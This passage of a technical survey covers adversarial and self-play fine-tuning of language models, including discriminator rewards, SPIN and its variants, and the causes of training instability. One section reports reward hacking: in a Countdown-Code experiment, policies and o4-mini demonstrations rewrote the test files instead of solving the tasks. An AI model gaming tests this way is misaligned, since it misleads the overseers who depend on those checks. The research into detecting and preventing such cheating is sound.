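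RLVR won slightly more often, but its stories were much more alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of the human stories. GPT-5.5 also classified 200 stories from each source by 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing. VARL's stories varied more than RLVR's and were closer to the human distribution. Several of these features overlap with the descriptions the discriminator was given, so the comparison partly measures what VARL was trained to match.

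The third experiment used Countdown-Code with a flawed verifier, which runs the model's solution against whatever test file the model returns. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 15,000 answers from o4-mini, which had cheated in a tenth of them by rewriting the tests. Under RLVR, the policy soon learned to edit the tests instead of doing the arithmetic. VARL raised true accuracy, measured with the original tests, from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as RLVR reached with a verifier that the model could not tamper with.

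A KL penalty did not prevent the cheating. RLVR cheated in more than 96% of its answers with penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, compared with 1% for VARL. The penalty is too small to offset the reward gained by cheating. Suppose the SFT model cheats in one answer out of a hundred, and a new policy always cheats in the same way. Its KL divergence from the SFT model is $\log 100=4.6$, so even the largest coefficient subtracts only 0.046 from its reward, while cheating can add almost 1.

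Under VARL, cheating briefly increased around step 30 and then fell almost to zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise cheating once it became common. That probably explains the fall, but not why the rate stayed so low. A tenth of the demonstrations also contain cheating, so if a share $h$ of the policy's passing answers contain it, the best discriminator gives those answers a score of $0.1/(0.1+h)$. This score is low when $h$ is large but exceeds 1/2 once $h$ drops below 0.1, so a policy that imitated the demonstrations exactly would still cheat about a tenth of the time. The policy may have cheated less than that because half of the policy answers used to train the discriminator came from a store covering the whole run, including the earlier burst of cheating. VARL would offer less protection if more of the demonstrations contained cheating.

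### Can a discriminator learn correctness?

In the bug-fixing experiment, training on the discriminator's score alone kept edits small but did not raise accuracy. Damani and colleagues conclude that edit style is easier to learn from demonstrations than correctness, because the examples show small edits directly but correctness only implicitly. Yet RAL, without a verifier, matched RLVR on two arithmetic tasks. One task was a version of Countdown-Code, on which Damani and colleagues' discriminator also achieved little on its own.

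| | VARL's discriminator alone, bug fixing | VARL's discriminator alone, Countdown-Code | RAL, Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 7B | 3B | 1.7B |
| Discriminator size | 7B | 3B | 1.7B to 32B |
| Reference answers | human fixes | o4-mini, 10% cheating | GPT-5.5, all checked |
| Training steps | about 170 | about 120 | up to 10,000 |
| Passes through the prompts | 1 | 1 | up to 43 |
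| Response limit in tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Result | no gain in accuracy | little gain | matches RLVR with the 32B discriminator |

RAL and VARL differ most in training time. RAL needed 4,000 steps, or about 17 passes through the prompts, to overtake RLVR, while VARL's runs stopped after one pass. One pass may have been enough for the policy to learn the size of a human edit, but not for the discriminator to start relying on correctness instead of such surface features.

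Discriminator size also matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because RAL clearly beat SFT on Countdown-Code even with a discriminator no larger than the policy. RAL's discriminator had an easier task, since it received only the arithmetic expression and a note about the test file, and its prompt listed the rules. VARL's discriminator received both files in full and learned from references that included some cheating solutions. RAL's policy was also already a reasoning model and had four times as much room to search for a solution.

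Bug fixing is probably harder for a discriminator than either version of Countdown-Code. Checking an expression takes a few arithmetic operations, while checking a program means working out what it does on inputs the discriminator never sees. Training on bug fixing for several thousand steps with a much larger discriminator would show how much of the failure came from the task itself, but neither team reports such a run. Until someone does, developers with working unit tests should keep them in the reward.

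Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give further evidence that a discriminator can keep judging style rather than correctness. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with a discriminator that read the full reasoning. When the discriminator learned only to separate the expert's solutions from the policy's, the policy reached 31% accuracy. When the discriminator's training labels also reflected whether the policy's answer agreed with the expert's, the policy reached 56%, and the correlation between the discriminator's scores and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. RAL avoids part of this problem by hiding the reasoning from the discriminator.

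### Scoring the steps of a solution

VARL and RAL give each answer a single score, which doesn't show where a long solution went wrong. A discriminator can instead score each step of the reasoning. Process reward models already do this, but they usually need people or other models to label individual steps as right or wrong.

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, avoid step labels by using the policy's own successes as demonstrations. The policy attempts problems with known answers, a program stores the correct solutions, and an AIRL discriminator learns to distinguish steps in the stored solutions from steps in new attempts. The reward for each step is the log-ratio $\log(\rho/\pi)$. If the stored solutions come from the current policy, Bayes' rule gives this ratio a simple meaning:

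$$\frac{\rho(\text{step}\mid\text{solution so far})}{\pi(\text{step}\mid\text{solution so far})}=\frac{P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{after the step})}{P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{before the step})}$$

An ideal discriminator therefore rewards each step according to how much it changes the chance of a correct answer. A step that raises the chance from 40% to 80% gets a reward of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and one that lowers it from 40% to 10% gets $-1.39$. In practice, the store also contains solutions from earlier versions of the policy, so the rewards only approximate these values.

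AIRL-S then combines this objective with ordinary GRPO on the final answer, giving each a weight of 0.5. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and using about 160,000 mathematics and programming problems, it raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 48.9 to 57.5. Much of that gain comes from reinforcement learning in general, as Jin and colleagues showed by varying the weight on the discriminator:

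| Weight on the discriminator | MATH500 | AMC | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (final answers only) | 76.6 | 54.2 | 81.6 |
| 0.5 | 80.2 | 59.0 | 83.3 |
| 1 | 79.4 | 57.8 | 80.7 |

The discriminator added between 1.7 and 4.8 points. AMC has only 83 questions, so its gain of 4.8 points is four more correct answers. Even the last row depends on a verifier, which selected the stored solutions. Using the trained discriminator to choose among several solutions raised the average on three mathematics benchmarks from 55.3 to 61.3.

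Fanconi and colleagues' method, R-AIRL, starts from an expert's written reasoning instead. It trains a discriminator on good and bad examples. The good examples are expert solutions and policy solutions that reach the expert's answer. The bad examples are policy solutions that reach a different answer and expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors. The discriminator can give one score at the end of a solution, one every 15 tokens, or one for every token.

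More detailed scores made training less stable. Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K with a single score, 78.8% with scores every 15 tokens, and 38.4% with scores for every token. SFT reached 70.1%. Across three models and three benchmarks, the best version of R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine cases, although picking the best of three versions for each case favours R-AIRL. Reinforcement learning on answer correctness beat R-AIRL in all nine.

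On these benchmarks, checking whether two answers agree is much the same as verifying one against an answer key, although Fanconi and colleagues describe R-AIRL as working without an external verifier. The main benefit is the detailed feedback. When one error was inserted into a correct solution, the largest drop in the token-level reward fell within one token of the error 48% to 66% of the time, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. The inserted errors were changed numbers and arithmetic signs, and the discriminator was also trained on such changes, so natural mistakes may be harder to locate.

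*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses more supervision than either method, because it needs known answers, reference reasoning and a stronger model's judgements. It splits each solution into passages of at most about 320 tokens, and the discriminator judges whether each passage is sound. The policy's reward is 1 for a correct final answer plus the share of passages judged sound. The discriminator gets one reward for distinguishing the policy's passages from DeepSeek-R1's, and another when its judgements agree with whether the final answer was correct. Before co-training, the discriminator learns from passages labelled by o4-mini.

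On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 61.3% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 43.7% to 53.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Qwen model's discriminator had only 1.5 billion parameters. These gains are over the starting models, so they include whatever ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems would have added. The additive reward also has a weakness that VARL avoids. A wrong answer whose passages all look sound receives a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer with no sound passages. Liu and colleagues rely on the discriminator's second reward to make such cases rare.

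### Adding a fixed discriminator to existing training

Co-training requires updating a second model throughout the run. *AAPA* (Qian, An and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by keeping the discriminator fixed. A stronger model, Qwen3-235B, answers all the training prompts in advance. The discriminator, adapted from an existing reward model called POLAR, then compares the policy's response with the stored one sentence by sentence and gives a similarity score from −1 to 1. Training adds this score, with a small weight, to an existing objective such as SFT or GRPO. Because the discriminator never adapts to the policy, the method is closer to ordinary training on a fixed learned reward, despite the word "adversarially" in its full name.

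The experiments used prompts with instructions that a program can check. Adding AAPA to GRPO raised the average score on two instruction-following benchmarks from 74.1 to 79.6 for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 86.9 to 88.2 for a 4-billion-parameter one. Results on other abilities were mixed, with small losses in mathematics for both models. Qian and colleagues highlight larger improvements of 5.77 and 3.75 points, but these compare a model that had SFT before GRPO with one that had GRPO alone. When both models in the comparison have SFT first, using AAPA in both stages adds 2.5 points at the smaller size and 0.9 at the larger.

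How the rewards were combined also mattered here. In a separate comparison, GRPO with only the verifier scored 76.3 on instruction following. Adding the discriminator's raw score to the verifier's reward lowered this to 68.5, while using the discriminator in a separate loss term raised it to 78.9. The separate term works best with a weight between 0.0001 and 0.01, so its advantage may come largely from giving the discriminator too little influence to override the verifier.

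## Self-play fine-tuning, where the model is its own discriminator

Self-play fine-tuning goes further than AAPA's frozen discriminator and has no separate discriminator at all, because it computes the discriminator's score from the language model's own probabilities and those of its previous version. A developer supplies demonstrations, has the model write one reply to each prompt, and trains with an ordinary loss instead of reinforcement learning. (Researchers also use "self-play" for training an attacker against a defender, which is a different game.)

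### Turning the policy into a discriminator

The method starts from the closed form for a policy step with a KL penalty,

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. The formula turns a reward into a policy, but it also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

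Every new policy is therefore the best response to some reward. The two models' probabilities determine all of that reward except the last term, which is the same for all replies to a prompt and so cancels when a discriminator compares two of those replies.

GAD's discriminator already trains on such comparisons, between a demonstration $y$ and the policy's reply $y'$. Putting the formula for $r$ in place of its score gives

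$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_k(y'\mid x)}\right)$$

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced this loss as SPIN. In each round, the current model $\pi_k$ replies to every prompt in the demonstration set, and a copy of it is trained to lower the loss. The copy then becomes $\pi_{k+1}$ and generates the replies for the next round. A single step trains both the discriminator and the policy, because the policy that defines the discriminator's scores is already the best response to them.

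Suppose the shop's model gives a human agent's reply a log-probability of −60 and its own reply −45. At the start of a round the new and old models are the same, so both scores are zero and the loss is $\log 2=0.69$. After some updates the log-probabilities are −57 and −52. With $\beta=0.1$, the agent's reply now scores 0.3 and the model's own −0.7, and the loss is 0.31. The strength of each update is proportional to one minus the sigmoid of the gap between the two scores, so it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27 for this pair. The new model still gives its own old reply the higher probability, because the loss depends only on how far each log-probability has moved from its old value.

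### How far one round should go

Chen and colleagues proved that, if the model can represent the result, the exact minimum of one round is

$$\pi_{k+1}\propto\pi_k\,(\rho/\pi_k)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is the demonstrators' distribution. This is the same step as with an ideal log-ratio reward, so $\beta=1$ reaches $\rho$ in one round and smaller values overshoot. Each round multiplies the error $\log\pi-\log\rho$ by $1-1/\beta$, apart from a constant. With $\beta=0.5$ that factor is −1, so the policy in the earlier two-answer example would alternate between 94% and 50% for answer A forever.

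Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for the first three rounds of their experiments. Solving each of those rounds exactly would have reversed the error and made it nine times larger. Training presumably stayed stable because two passes over the data at a low learning rate left the model far from the minimum. Li and colleagues later proved that the divergence from the demonstrators shrinks in every round, but they had to assume that $\beta$ is at least 1.

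### The likeness to preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on pairs of replies in which a person or a strong model has picked the better one. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a fine-tuning toolkit, describes DPO's loss as identical to SPIN's. SPIN needs no preference labels because it always treats the demonstration as the better reply and the model's own reply as the worse one. It also replaces the old model after every round, whereas standard DPO trains once against a fixed model. With the logistic loss that Chen and colleagues used for SPIN, the two methods differ only in their data and schedule. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call them fundamentally different, partly because SPIN also works with other loss functions.

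Because SPIN has no preference labels, it teaches the model which reply came from the demonstrators, whereas DPO teaches it which reply is better. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, object that SPIN therefore penalises a correct solution merely for being worded differently from the reference. With many demonstrations for each prompt, these penalties would cancel out, because wording that the demonstrators and the model use equally often would be rewarded as often as it was penalised. Most data sets have only one demonstration per prompt, so the penalties have to cancel out across similar prompts.

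### The original results

Chen and colleagues started from a version of Mistral-7B already trained with SFT on 200,000 chat conversations. They reused 50,000 of the prompts for four rounds of SPIN and tested the model on six benchmarks.

| Model | Average of six | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 58.1 | 26.8 | 43.7 | 60.9 |
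| One more pass of SFT | 57.2 | 25.9 | 44.4 | 57.9 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.8 | 35.1 | 49.2 | 60.0 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.2 | 39.0 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs rated by GPT-4 | 61.3 | 33.4 | 55.2 | 58.5 |

More SFT made the model slightly worse, so SPIN extracted something from the demonstrations that repeated training on them did not. Over three quarters of its gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The improvement shrank from 2.7 points in the first round to 0.2 in the fourth, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the model approaching a limit. But they had cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds and raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 for the last one, and both changes make updates smaller.

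These scores are now of historical interest, since Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from 2025, solves 85% of GSM8K before any such training. OpenAI's models wrote the conversations that served as demonstrations, so SPIN was in effect distilling them, although the paper presents it as needing no stronger model.

One of the paper's examples suggests how shallow the imitation could be. The question was how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. The demonstration includes a disclaimer about lacking access to the latest data and refers the reader to official statistics. After three rounds of SPIN, the model opened with a similar disclaimer, then gave growth forecasts that it attributed to a 2019 PwC report.

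### Repairs to the loss

SPIN's loss depends only on the gap between two scores. In the example of the missing parcel, the agent's reply could have fallen from −60 to −62 and the model's own from −45 to −57. The gap would again be 1 and the loss 0.31, even though the agent's reply had become less likely. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, found that the demonstrations' scores did fall below zero during SPIN training, which means the model was giving them less probability than before. The lost probability goes to other replies, which may be worse than either reply in the pair.

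Their method, generalised self-imitation learning (GSIL), scores each reply separately, as an ordinary discriminator does. Its logistic version minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-s(x,y')\big),\qquad s(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}+\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ adjusts the weight on demonstrations. The term with $Z(x)$ no longer cancels, but it disappears for another reason. With $\beta=1$ and the ideal reward $\log(\rho/\pi_k)$, $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\rho$ over all replies, which is 1.

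Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the preferred replies from a preference data set. GPT-4's ratings determined which replies were preferred, so preference labels did influence the demonstrations. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, SFT scored 26.8%, SPIN 31.7% and GSIL 36.6%. GSIL's lead over SPIN amounts to eight of the benchmark's 164 problems. On GSM8K, SFT scored 28.1%, SPIN 28.6% and GSIL 31.8%.

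*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives nearly the same loss from noise-contrastive estimation, which learns a distribution by distinguishing its samples from noise. With equal numbers of real and generated replies, SPACE is GSIL's logistic version with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$. On two 7-billion-parameter models it raised some scores by about ten points, and with 50,000 demonstrations it outperformed SFT with 200,000.

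The argument for SPACE is that SPIN's loss becomes flat. When the model's reply is identical to the demonstration, the two scores cancel and every policy has the same loss. But a model can match the demonstrators' distribution while its individual replies still differ from theirs, and the proof by Chen and colleagues implies that any change to the policy then raises the average logistic loss. SPIN did get worse after its best round in the SPACE experiments, but overshooting and sampling noise may explain this better than a flat loss.

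*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a third reply, written by the model as it was before any self-play. Its method, T-SPIN, trains the model to score the demonstration above its current reply and its current reply above the original one. The second comparison still provides a training signal when the gap between the demonstration and the current reply has closed. T-SPIN also replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so the score no longer depends on the old model and becomes a multiple of $\log\pi(y\mid x)$. A higher score therefore always means a higher probability. Under SPIN, a reply with a higher score can have a lower probability, as in the parcel example, and Wang, Sun and colleagues observed this in training. With a quarter of the demonstrations, T-SPIN roughly matched SFT on the full data.

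Removing the old model has a drawback, though. When a policy already matches the demonstrators, T-SPIN's first comparison has its lowest loss if all replies are equally likely. That comparison therefore pulls a perfect imitator away from the demonstrations, and the second comparison may not exactly offset this pull.

### Self-play as adversarial imitation

Li and colleagues showed that SPIN and several preference methods solve one adversarial imitation problem:

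$$\max_r\min_\pi\; g\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big)-\psi(r)$$

The link function $g$ sets how much weight a given gap between the two average rewards gets, and the regulariser $\psi$ constrains the reward. Together they determine which divergence training reduces. GAIL and IQ-Learn fit the same scheme with other regularisers.

| Method | Target of imitation | Link function | Restraint on the reward | Divergence |
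|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN with a linear loss | demonstrations | identity | a limit of any size | total variation |
| SPIN | demonstrations | logistic | a limit of any size | KL |
| SPIF | demonstrations | identity | a cost for large squared rewards | mixed $\chi^2$ |
| Iterative DPO | a preference judge | logistic | a limit of any size | KL |
| SPPO and INPO | a preference judge | identity | a cost for large squared rewards | mixed $\chi^2$ |

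The preference methods use no demonstrations. In SPPO, for example, a judge estimates the probability that each of the model's replies would beat the model's typical reply. A reply with a 70% chance of winning counts as 70% demonstration and 30% policy output.

SPIF, short for self-play imitation fine-tuning, is the new method that Li and colleagues derived from this scheme. Its loss pulls the score $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_k)$ towards $1/c$ for demonstrations and towards $-1/c$ for the model's own replies, where $c$ sets the cost of large rewards. The ideal reward is

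$$r^*(y)=\frac1c\cdot\frac{\rho(y)-\pi(y)}{\rho(y)+\pi(y)}=\frac{2D^*(y)-1}{c}$$

With $c=2$, the value used in the experiments, this equals $D^*-\tfrac12$. This is the same reward that VARL gets from a separate discriminator, apart from the constant. The mixed $\chi^2$ divergence is then a multiple of the Le Cam divergence.

Li and colleagues also bounded the duality gap, which measures how much the reward and the policy could still gain by changing while the other stayed fixed. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the gap after $K$ rounds is at most a constant times

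$$\frac{(D+B)R^2}{\sqrt K}$$

Here $D$ and $B$ measure how far the policy and the reward may have to move. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. SPIN has no fixed $R$, so the bound gives it no guarantee. This is the main theoretical argument for SPIF, but it is weaker than it looks because the gap is measured in units of reward and so shrinks when rewards do. In practice, $c=8$, which allows only small rewards, did worse than $c=2$.

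The theorem also assumes that the model can represent both the expert and the ideal reward exactly. SFT already does well under that condition, so the theorem does not cover the cases where developers most need an alternative. It applies only to the identity link and to the average of the policies from all rounds, whereas developers use the policy from the last round. Li and colleagues acknowledge the capacity assumption and the restriction to averages.

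### How large the gains are

Li and colleagues trained three models on 50,000 chat demonstrations from the same collection that Chen and colleagues used. The scores below are for Qwen3-4B, with the self-play methods run for three rounds. ARC consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense.

| Training | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
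| None | 51.62 | 68.33 | 67.57 | 65.43 | 84.91 |
| SFT | 54.46 | 68.58 | 69.68 | 66.80 | 85.67 |
| SPIN | 55.12 | 68.06 | 68.32 | 67.61 | 86.31 |
| SPACE | 56.84 | 68.16 | 70.34 | 67.45 | 87.24 |
| SPIF | 57.11 | 68.83 | 71.92 | 68.82 | 88.55 |

SPIF scored highest on every test, while SPIN fell below SFT on HellaSwag and below the untrained model on MMLU. Averaged over the first four tests, SPIF beat SFT by 1.8 points on Qwen3-4B, 1.2 on Mistral-7B and 0.7 on Qwen3-14B. SPIN's average was within 0.2 points of SFT's on all three models, so its large early gains did not recur.

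These differences are modest. Li and colleagues used five random seeds but report no margins of error. Wu, Wang and Yao report about ±1.4 points for their results on ARC. By that standard, SPIF's lead of 2.7 points over SFT on ARC is probably real, but its lead of 0.3 over SPACE could easily be chance. The first four tests are multiple choice, so they don't measure whether the model's written replies have come to resemble the demonstrations.

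SPIF may not owe its advantage to bounded rewards either. With the published setting of $\beta=0.001$, a score of 0.5 would require multiplying a demonstration's probability by $e^{500}$, and few replies start out improbable enough to allow that. The loss also penalizes the size of each update, and removing this penalty lowered the HellaSwag score by 1.9 points and the scores on the other three multiple-choice tests by less than 0.4 each. Whatever the cause, training was smoother with SPIF than with SPIN. The size of SPIN's gradients fell from nearly 10,000 to about 0.0001, while SPIF's stayed mostly between 10 and 100.

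### One model in two explicit roles

Wu, Wang and Yao's method, SGALM, keeps the discriminator but uses the same language model as both generator and discriminator. To generate, the model is given four real examples and writes a new one, including the question. With a second prompt, it classifies an example as real or fake, and the relative probabilities of the two words give $D$. Training alternates between the two roles, as in a GAN, but both update the same weights.

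With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, SGALM scored 72.7 on GSM8K, compared with 69.3 for SPIN and 68.6 for SFT. On ARC, SGALM scored 53.0, SPIN 48.9 and SFT 51.4. Without discriminator training, SGALM's score fell to 70.6 on GSM8K and 52.6 on ARC, though the ARC drop is within the margin of error. The model learned to distinguish generated examples from real ones within one round of training. It initially gave both a probability of about 0.99 of being real, but after that round the generated ones averaged below 0.2. Wu, Wang and Yao therefore rescaled the scores within each batch, much as GRPO does, so that small differences among generated examples could still guide training.

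### Whether the demonstrations set a ceiling

Critics often object that self-play on demonstrations can never produce a model better than whoever wrote them. Chen and colleagues accept this for a fixed set of demonstrations, and Li and colleagues argue that it follows from the imitation objective. In a longer run of six rounds, SPIF's average score stopped improving after the third. This plateau could reflect such a ceiling, or the model may have already learned all it could from the 50,000 prompts.

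The objection is correct about what the loss rewards. Suppose the shop's agents apply the refund rules correctly 80% of the time and the model 90%. The log-ratio reward is $\log(0.8/0.9)=-0.12$ for a correct reply and $\log(0.2/0.1)=0.69$ for a wrong one. Training would therefore raise the model's error rate until it matched the agents'.

The model can still score higher than its demonstrators on tests. If it matches the agents exactly, it can always give its most probable answer, and if the agents' mistakes are occasional slips, that answer is correct far more than 80% of the time. Demonstrations of one skill also don't limit how well the model performs at another. Qwen3-4B solved 84.9% of GSM8K before training, probably more than the 2023 OpenAI models that generated the demonstrations could, and SPIF still raised this to 88.6%. The demonstrations were general conversations, so training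 probably taught the model little mathematics and instead helped it use what it already knew.

Training a model to surpass the demonstrators on the task they demonstrated requires information that the demonstrations don't contain. In SPPO and INPO, the preference judge supplies this information, so its reliability limits how much the model can improve. For refund rules, a verifier would supply it, and combining the verifier with the discriminator, as VARL does, would stop the wrong replies from earning the higher reward.

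## Why discriminator training becomes unstable and what steadies it

Unlike self-play, RAL, GAD and VARL use a separate discriminator, so each policy update changes the answers the discriminator must recognise, and each discriminator update changes the policy's reward. Damani and colleagues call the resulting instability one of the main challenges of adversarial learning and acknowledge that VARL reduces but does not eliminate it. Most failures are recognisable in the training curves, which helps a developer choose a remedy.

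### A discriminator that is too accurate

Telling two sets of texts apart is usually easier than writing texts that belong to one of them. Early in training, the discriminator can therefore become almost perfect while the policy is still poor, and all the policy's answers then get nearly the same score. Suppose the discriminator gives two replies about a missing parcel probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 of being human. The first probability is ten times the second, but the rewards differ by only 0.0009, which would hardly change the policy if GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation. That division scales small differences up to the same size as large ones, including any that are just noise. While this problem lasts, discriminator accuracy stays near 100% and the policy's average reward stays near zero.

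One remedy is a warm-up. GAD's initial round of SFT brings the student's answers closer to the teacher's, so that the discriminator's scores can vary. Another is to hold the discriminator back, as RAL does by skipping updates while recent accuracy is above a threshold. A little theory shows why skipping costs little. If a discriminator sees equal numbers of demonstrations and policy answers,

$$\text{accuracy}\le\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}(\rho,\pi)}{2}$$

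where TV is the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. At 75% accuracy, the threshold in most of RAL's experiments, at least half of the policy's probability is therefore in the wrong place, and the current discriminator can already detect this. RAL still forces an update after 20 or 50 skipped ones, depending on the task, so that the scores don't become outdated.

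A discriminator can be highly accurate without stopping the student from learning. When Ma and colleagues trained a student with GAD, the discriminator ranked the teacher's answer first in 89% of new comparisons on average, and the student still improved. GAD's reward is a raw score instead of a probability, and raw scores can stay far apart even when all the probabilities are close to zero. In the parcel example, the log-ratios are −6.9 and −9.2.

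### Shortcuts through length and formatting

A discriminator tends to learn the simplest differences first. If the shop's human agents write shorter replies than the assistant, the discriminator can tell them apart by length alone. The assistant then shortens its replies, perhaps too much, and the next discriminator starts to score long ones higher. When this happens, the average response length drifts or swings, as it did when VARL's discriminator was given whole stories.

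The remedy is to remove the shortcut from the discriminator's input. Besides hiding the policy's reasoning, Bou and colleagues put each abstract, real or generated, on a single line and collapsed repeated spaces, so that the discriminator could not use layout to tell them apart. In the chemistry task, a program rejected any answer that wasn't a sequence of element symbols and counts. The program did not check whether the formula was correct, so the discriminator still had to learn to judge that.

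VARL's story descriptions and PARED's eight features restrict the discriminator's input much further. A small discriminator that uses a few chosen features also seems easier to train, since Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability when they alternated updates to PARED's classifier and policy.

### Returning to old tricks

A discriminator trained only on the policy's latest answers can stop recognising earlier ones. Suppose a shop's assistant opens every reply with a cheerful greeting until the discriminator penalises the greeting and the assistant stops using it. After many updates without such replies, the greeting may earn a high reward again, and the assistant returns to it.

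This problem gives training curves a sawtooth shape, as the reward rises while a trick works and falls once the discriminator adapts. Bou and colleagues saw a sawtooth in RAL, but the shape alone doesn't prove that the policy is repeating old tricks, because each rise could come from a new and subtler one. Testing the discriminator on stored answers can distinguish the two cases. In the experiment with grant abstracts, its accuracy on current abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on old ones stayed high. The policy therefore had little to gain from returning to old tricks.

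Those stored answers were also part of the remedy. A third of each discriminator batch came from a replay buffer, a store that covered the last 500 batches of generated abstracts. In addition, the reward came from a second copy of the discriminator whose weights $\bar\phi$ slowly followed those of the trained copy, $\phi$:

$$\bar\phi\leftarrow0.995\,\bar\phi+0.005\,\phi$$

At this rate, the second copy needs about 140 updates to cover half the distance to a new set of weights. This delay smooths the reward but also gives the policy more time to exploit each new trick. Bou and colleagues used both techniques only for the grant abstracts, so their separate effects are unknown. The share of evaluators fooled still fluctuated during training.

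Ma and colleagues tested replay on its own. In their version of GAD, half of each discriminator batch comes from a pool of earlier comparisons between teacher and student, covering about 16 training steps. The old comparisons replace new ones, so discriminator training needs no extra computation. The student still trains only on its newest answers.

Replay changes the reward that the discriminator learns. The best score becomes $\log(\rho/q)$, where $q$ is a mixture of the student's current and earlier answers. Suppose the teacher gives answer A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, while the student currently gives A with probability 0.2 but averaged 0.5 over the stored answers. Without replay, A scores 2.77 higher than B. With replay, $q(A)$ is the average of 0.2 and 0.5, or 0.35, and the gap shrinks to 2.01, so a temporary swing in the student's behaviour has less effect on the reward.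 Replay also biases the reward. If the student now matches the teacher exactly but the stored answers still average 0.5, A scores 0.77 higher than B, and training pushes the student past its target until the stored answers reflect its new behaviour. That takes about 16 steps here, but the same bias could last for hundreds of steps with RAL's much larger store.

Replay beat ordinary GAD in all 24 combinations of two students (with 7 and 8 billion parameters), four sets of prompts and three language models as graders. Average gains were 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and grader. The 24 results are not independent, because they share prompts and trained models, but each student had three training runs per method. In the one run with published accuracy curves, the standard deviation of the discriminator's accuracy was 0.068 with replay and 0.087 with ordinary GAD. Over 748 updates,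 accuracy dropped below chance once with replay and six times with ordinary GAD. Since ordinary GAD was already fairly steady by this measure, the better answers may come more from the changed reward than from smoother training.

### Rewards without limits

With an unbounded reward such as the log-ratio, a single answer can dominate an update. When this happens, the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the training objective changes with the model's parameters, spikes.

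Li and colleagues warn that SPIN's implied rewards can also become arbitrarily large. SPIN's logistic loss keeps falling as the gap between the demonstration's score and the score of the model's own reply grows, so training keeps widening the gap. Updates become very weak when the gap is large. At a gap of 19, a pair's update is about 90 million times weaker than at the start. Li and colleagues also point to pairs in which the model's reply is at least as good as the demonstration. These pairs contain no consistent difference in quality to learn, so the model may overfit their irregularities.

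VARL and RAL avoid the problem by using the bounded reward $D$, and SPIF by penalising large rewards. The shape of a bounded reward can matter as well. The best function in the evolutionary search by Chirra and colleagues, which they call DAIL, is

$$r=\tfrac12\,\sigma(x)\,\big(1+\tanh x\big)=\frac{D^3}{D^2+(1-D)^2},\qquad x=\log\frac{\rho}{\pi}$$

The second form follows because $\sigma(x)=D$ for the best discriminator and $\tfrac12(1+\tanh x)=\sigma(2x)$. At $D=0.14$, which indicates nearly random behaviour in the tasks tested, DAIL's reward is 0.004. Using $D$ itself as the reward would give 0.14, and GAIL's reward would be 0.15, so both still reward poor behaviour. On the video game used for the search, DAIL brought the policy 20% closer to the expert than GAIL did, while $D$ alone did worse than both DAIL and $\sigma(2x)$.

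This may not carry over to language models, because Chirra and colleagues tested only simulated control tasks and simple games. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a small reward shared by all the poor answers has no effect. DAIL would also shrink the differences among low-scoring answers, which a weak policy needs in order to start learning.

### Why freezing the discriminator is no cure

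Freezing the discriminator would stop the reward function from changing, but it would also let the policy exploit the same discriminator mistakes for the rest of training. Bou and colleagues showed this in an experiment on generating research abstracts, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the frozen discriminator. Haiku compared each generated abstract with a randomly chosen real one, and the policy earned a reward of 1 if Haiku mistook the generated abstract for the real one and 0 otherwise. The policy's prompt named no field, but all the real abstracts were biomedical, and Haiku was even told this in its prompt.

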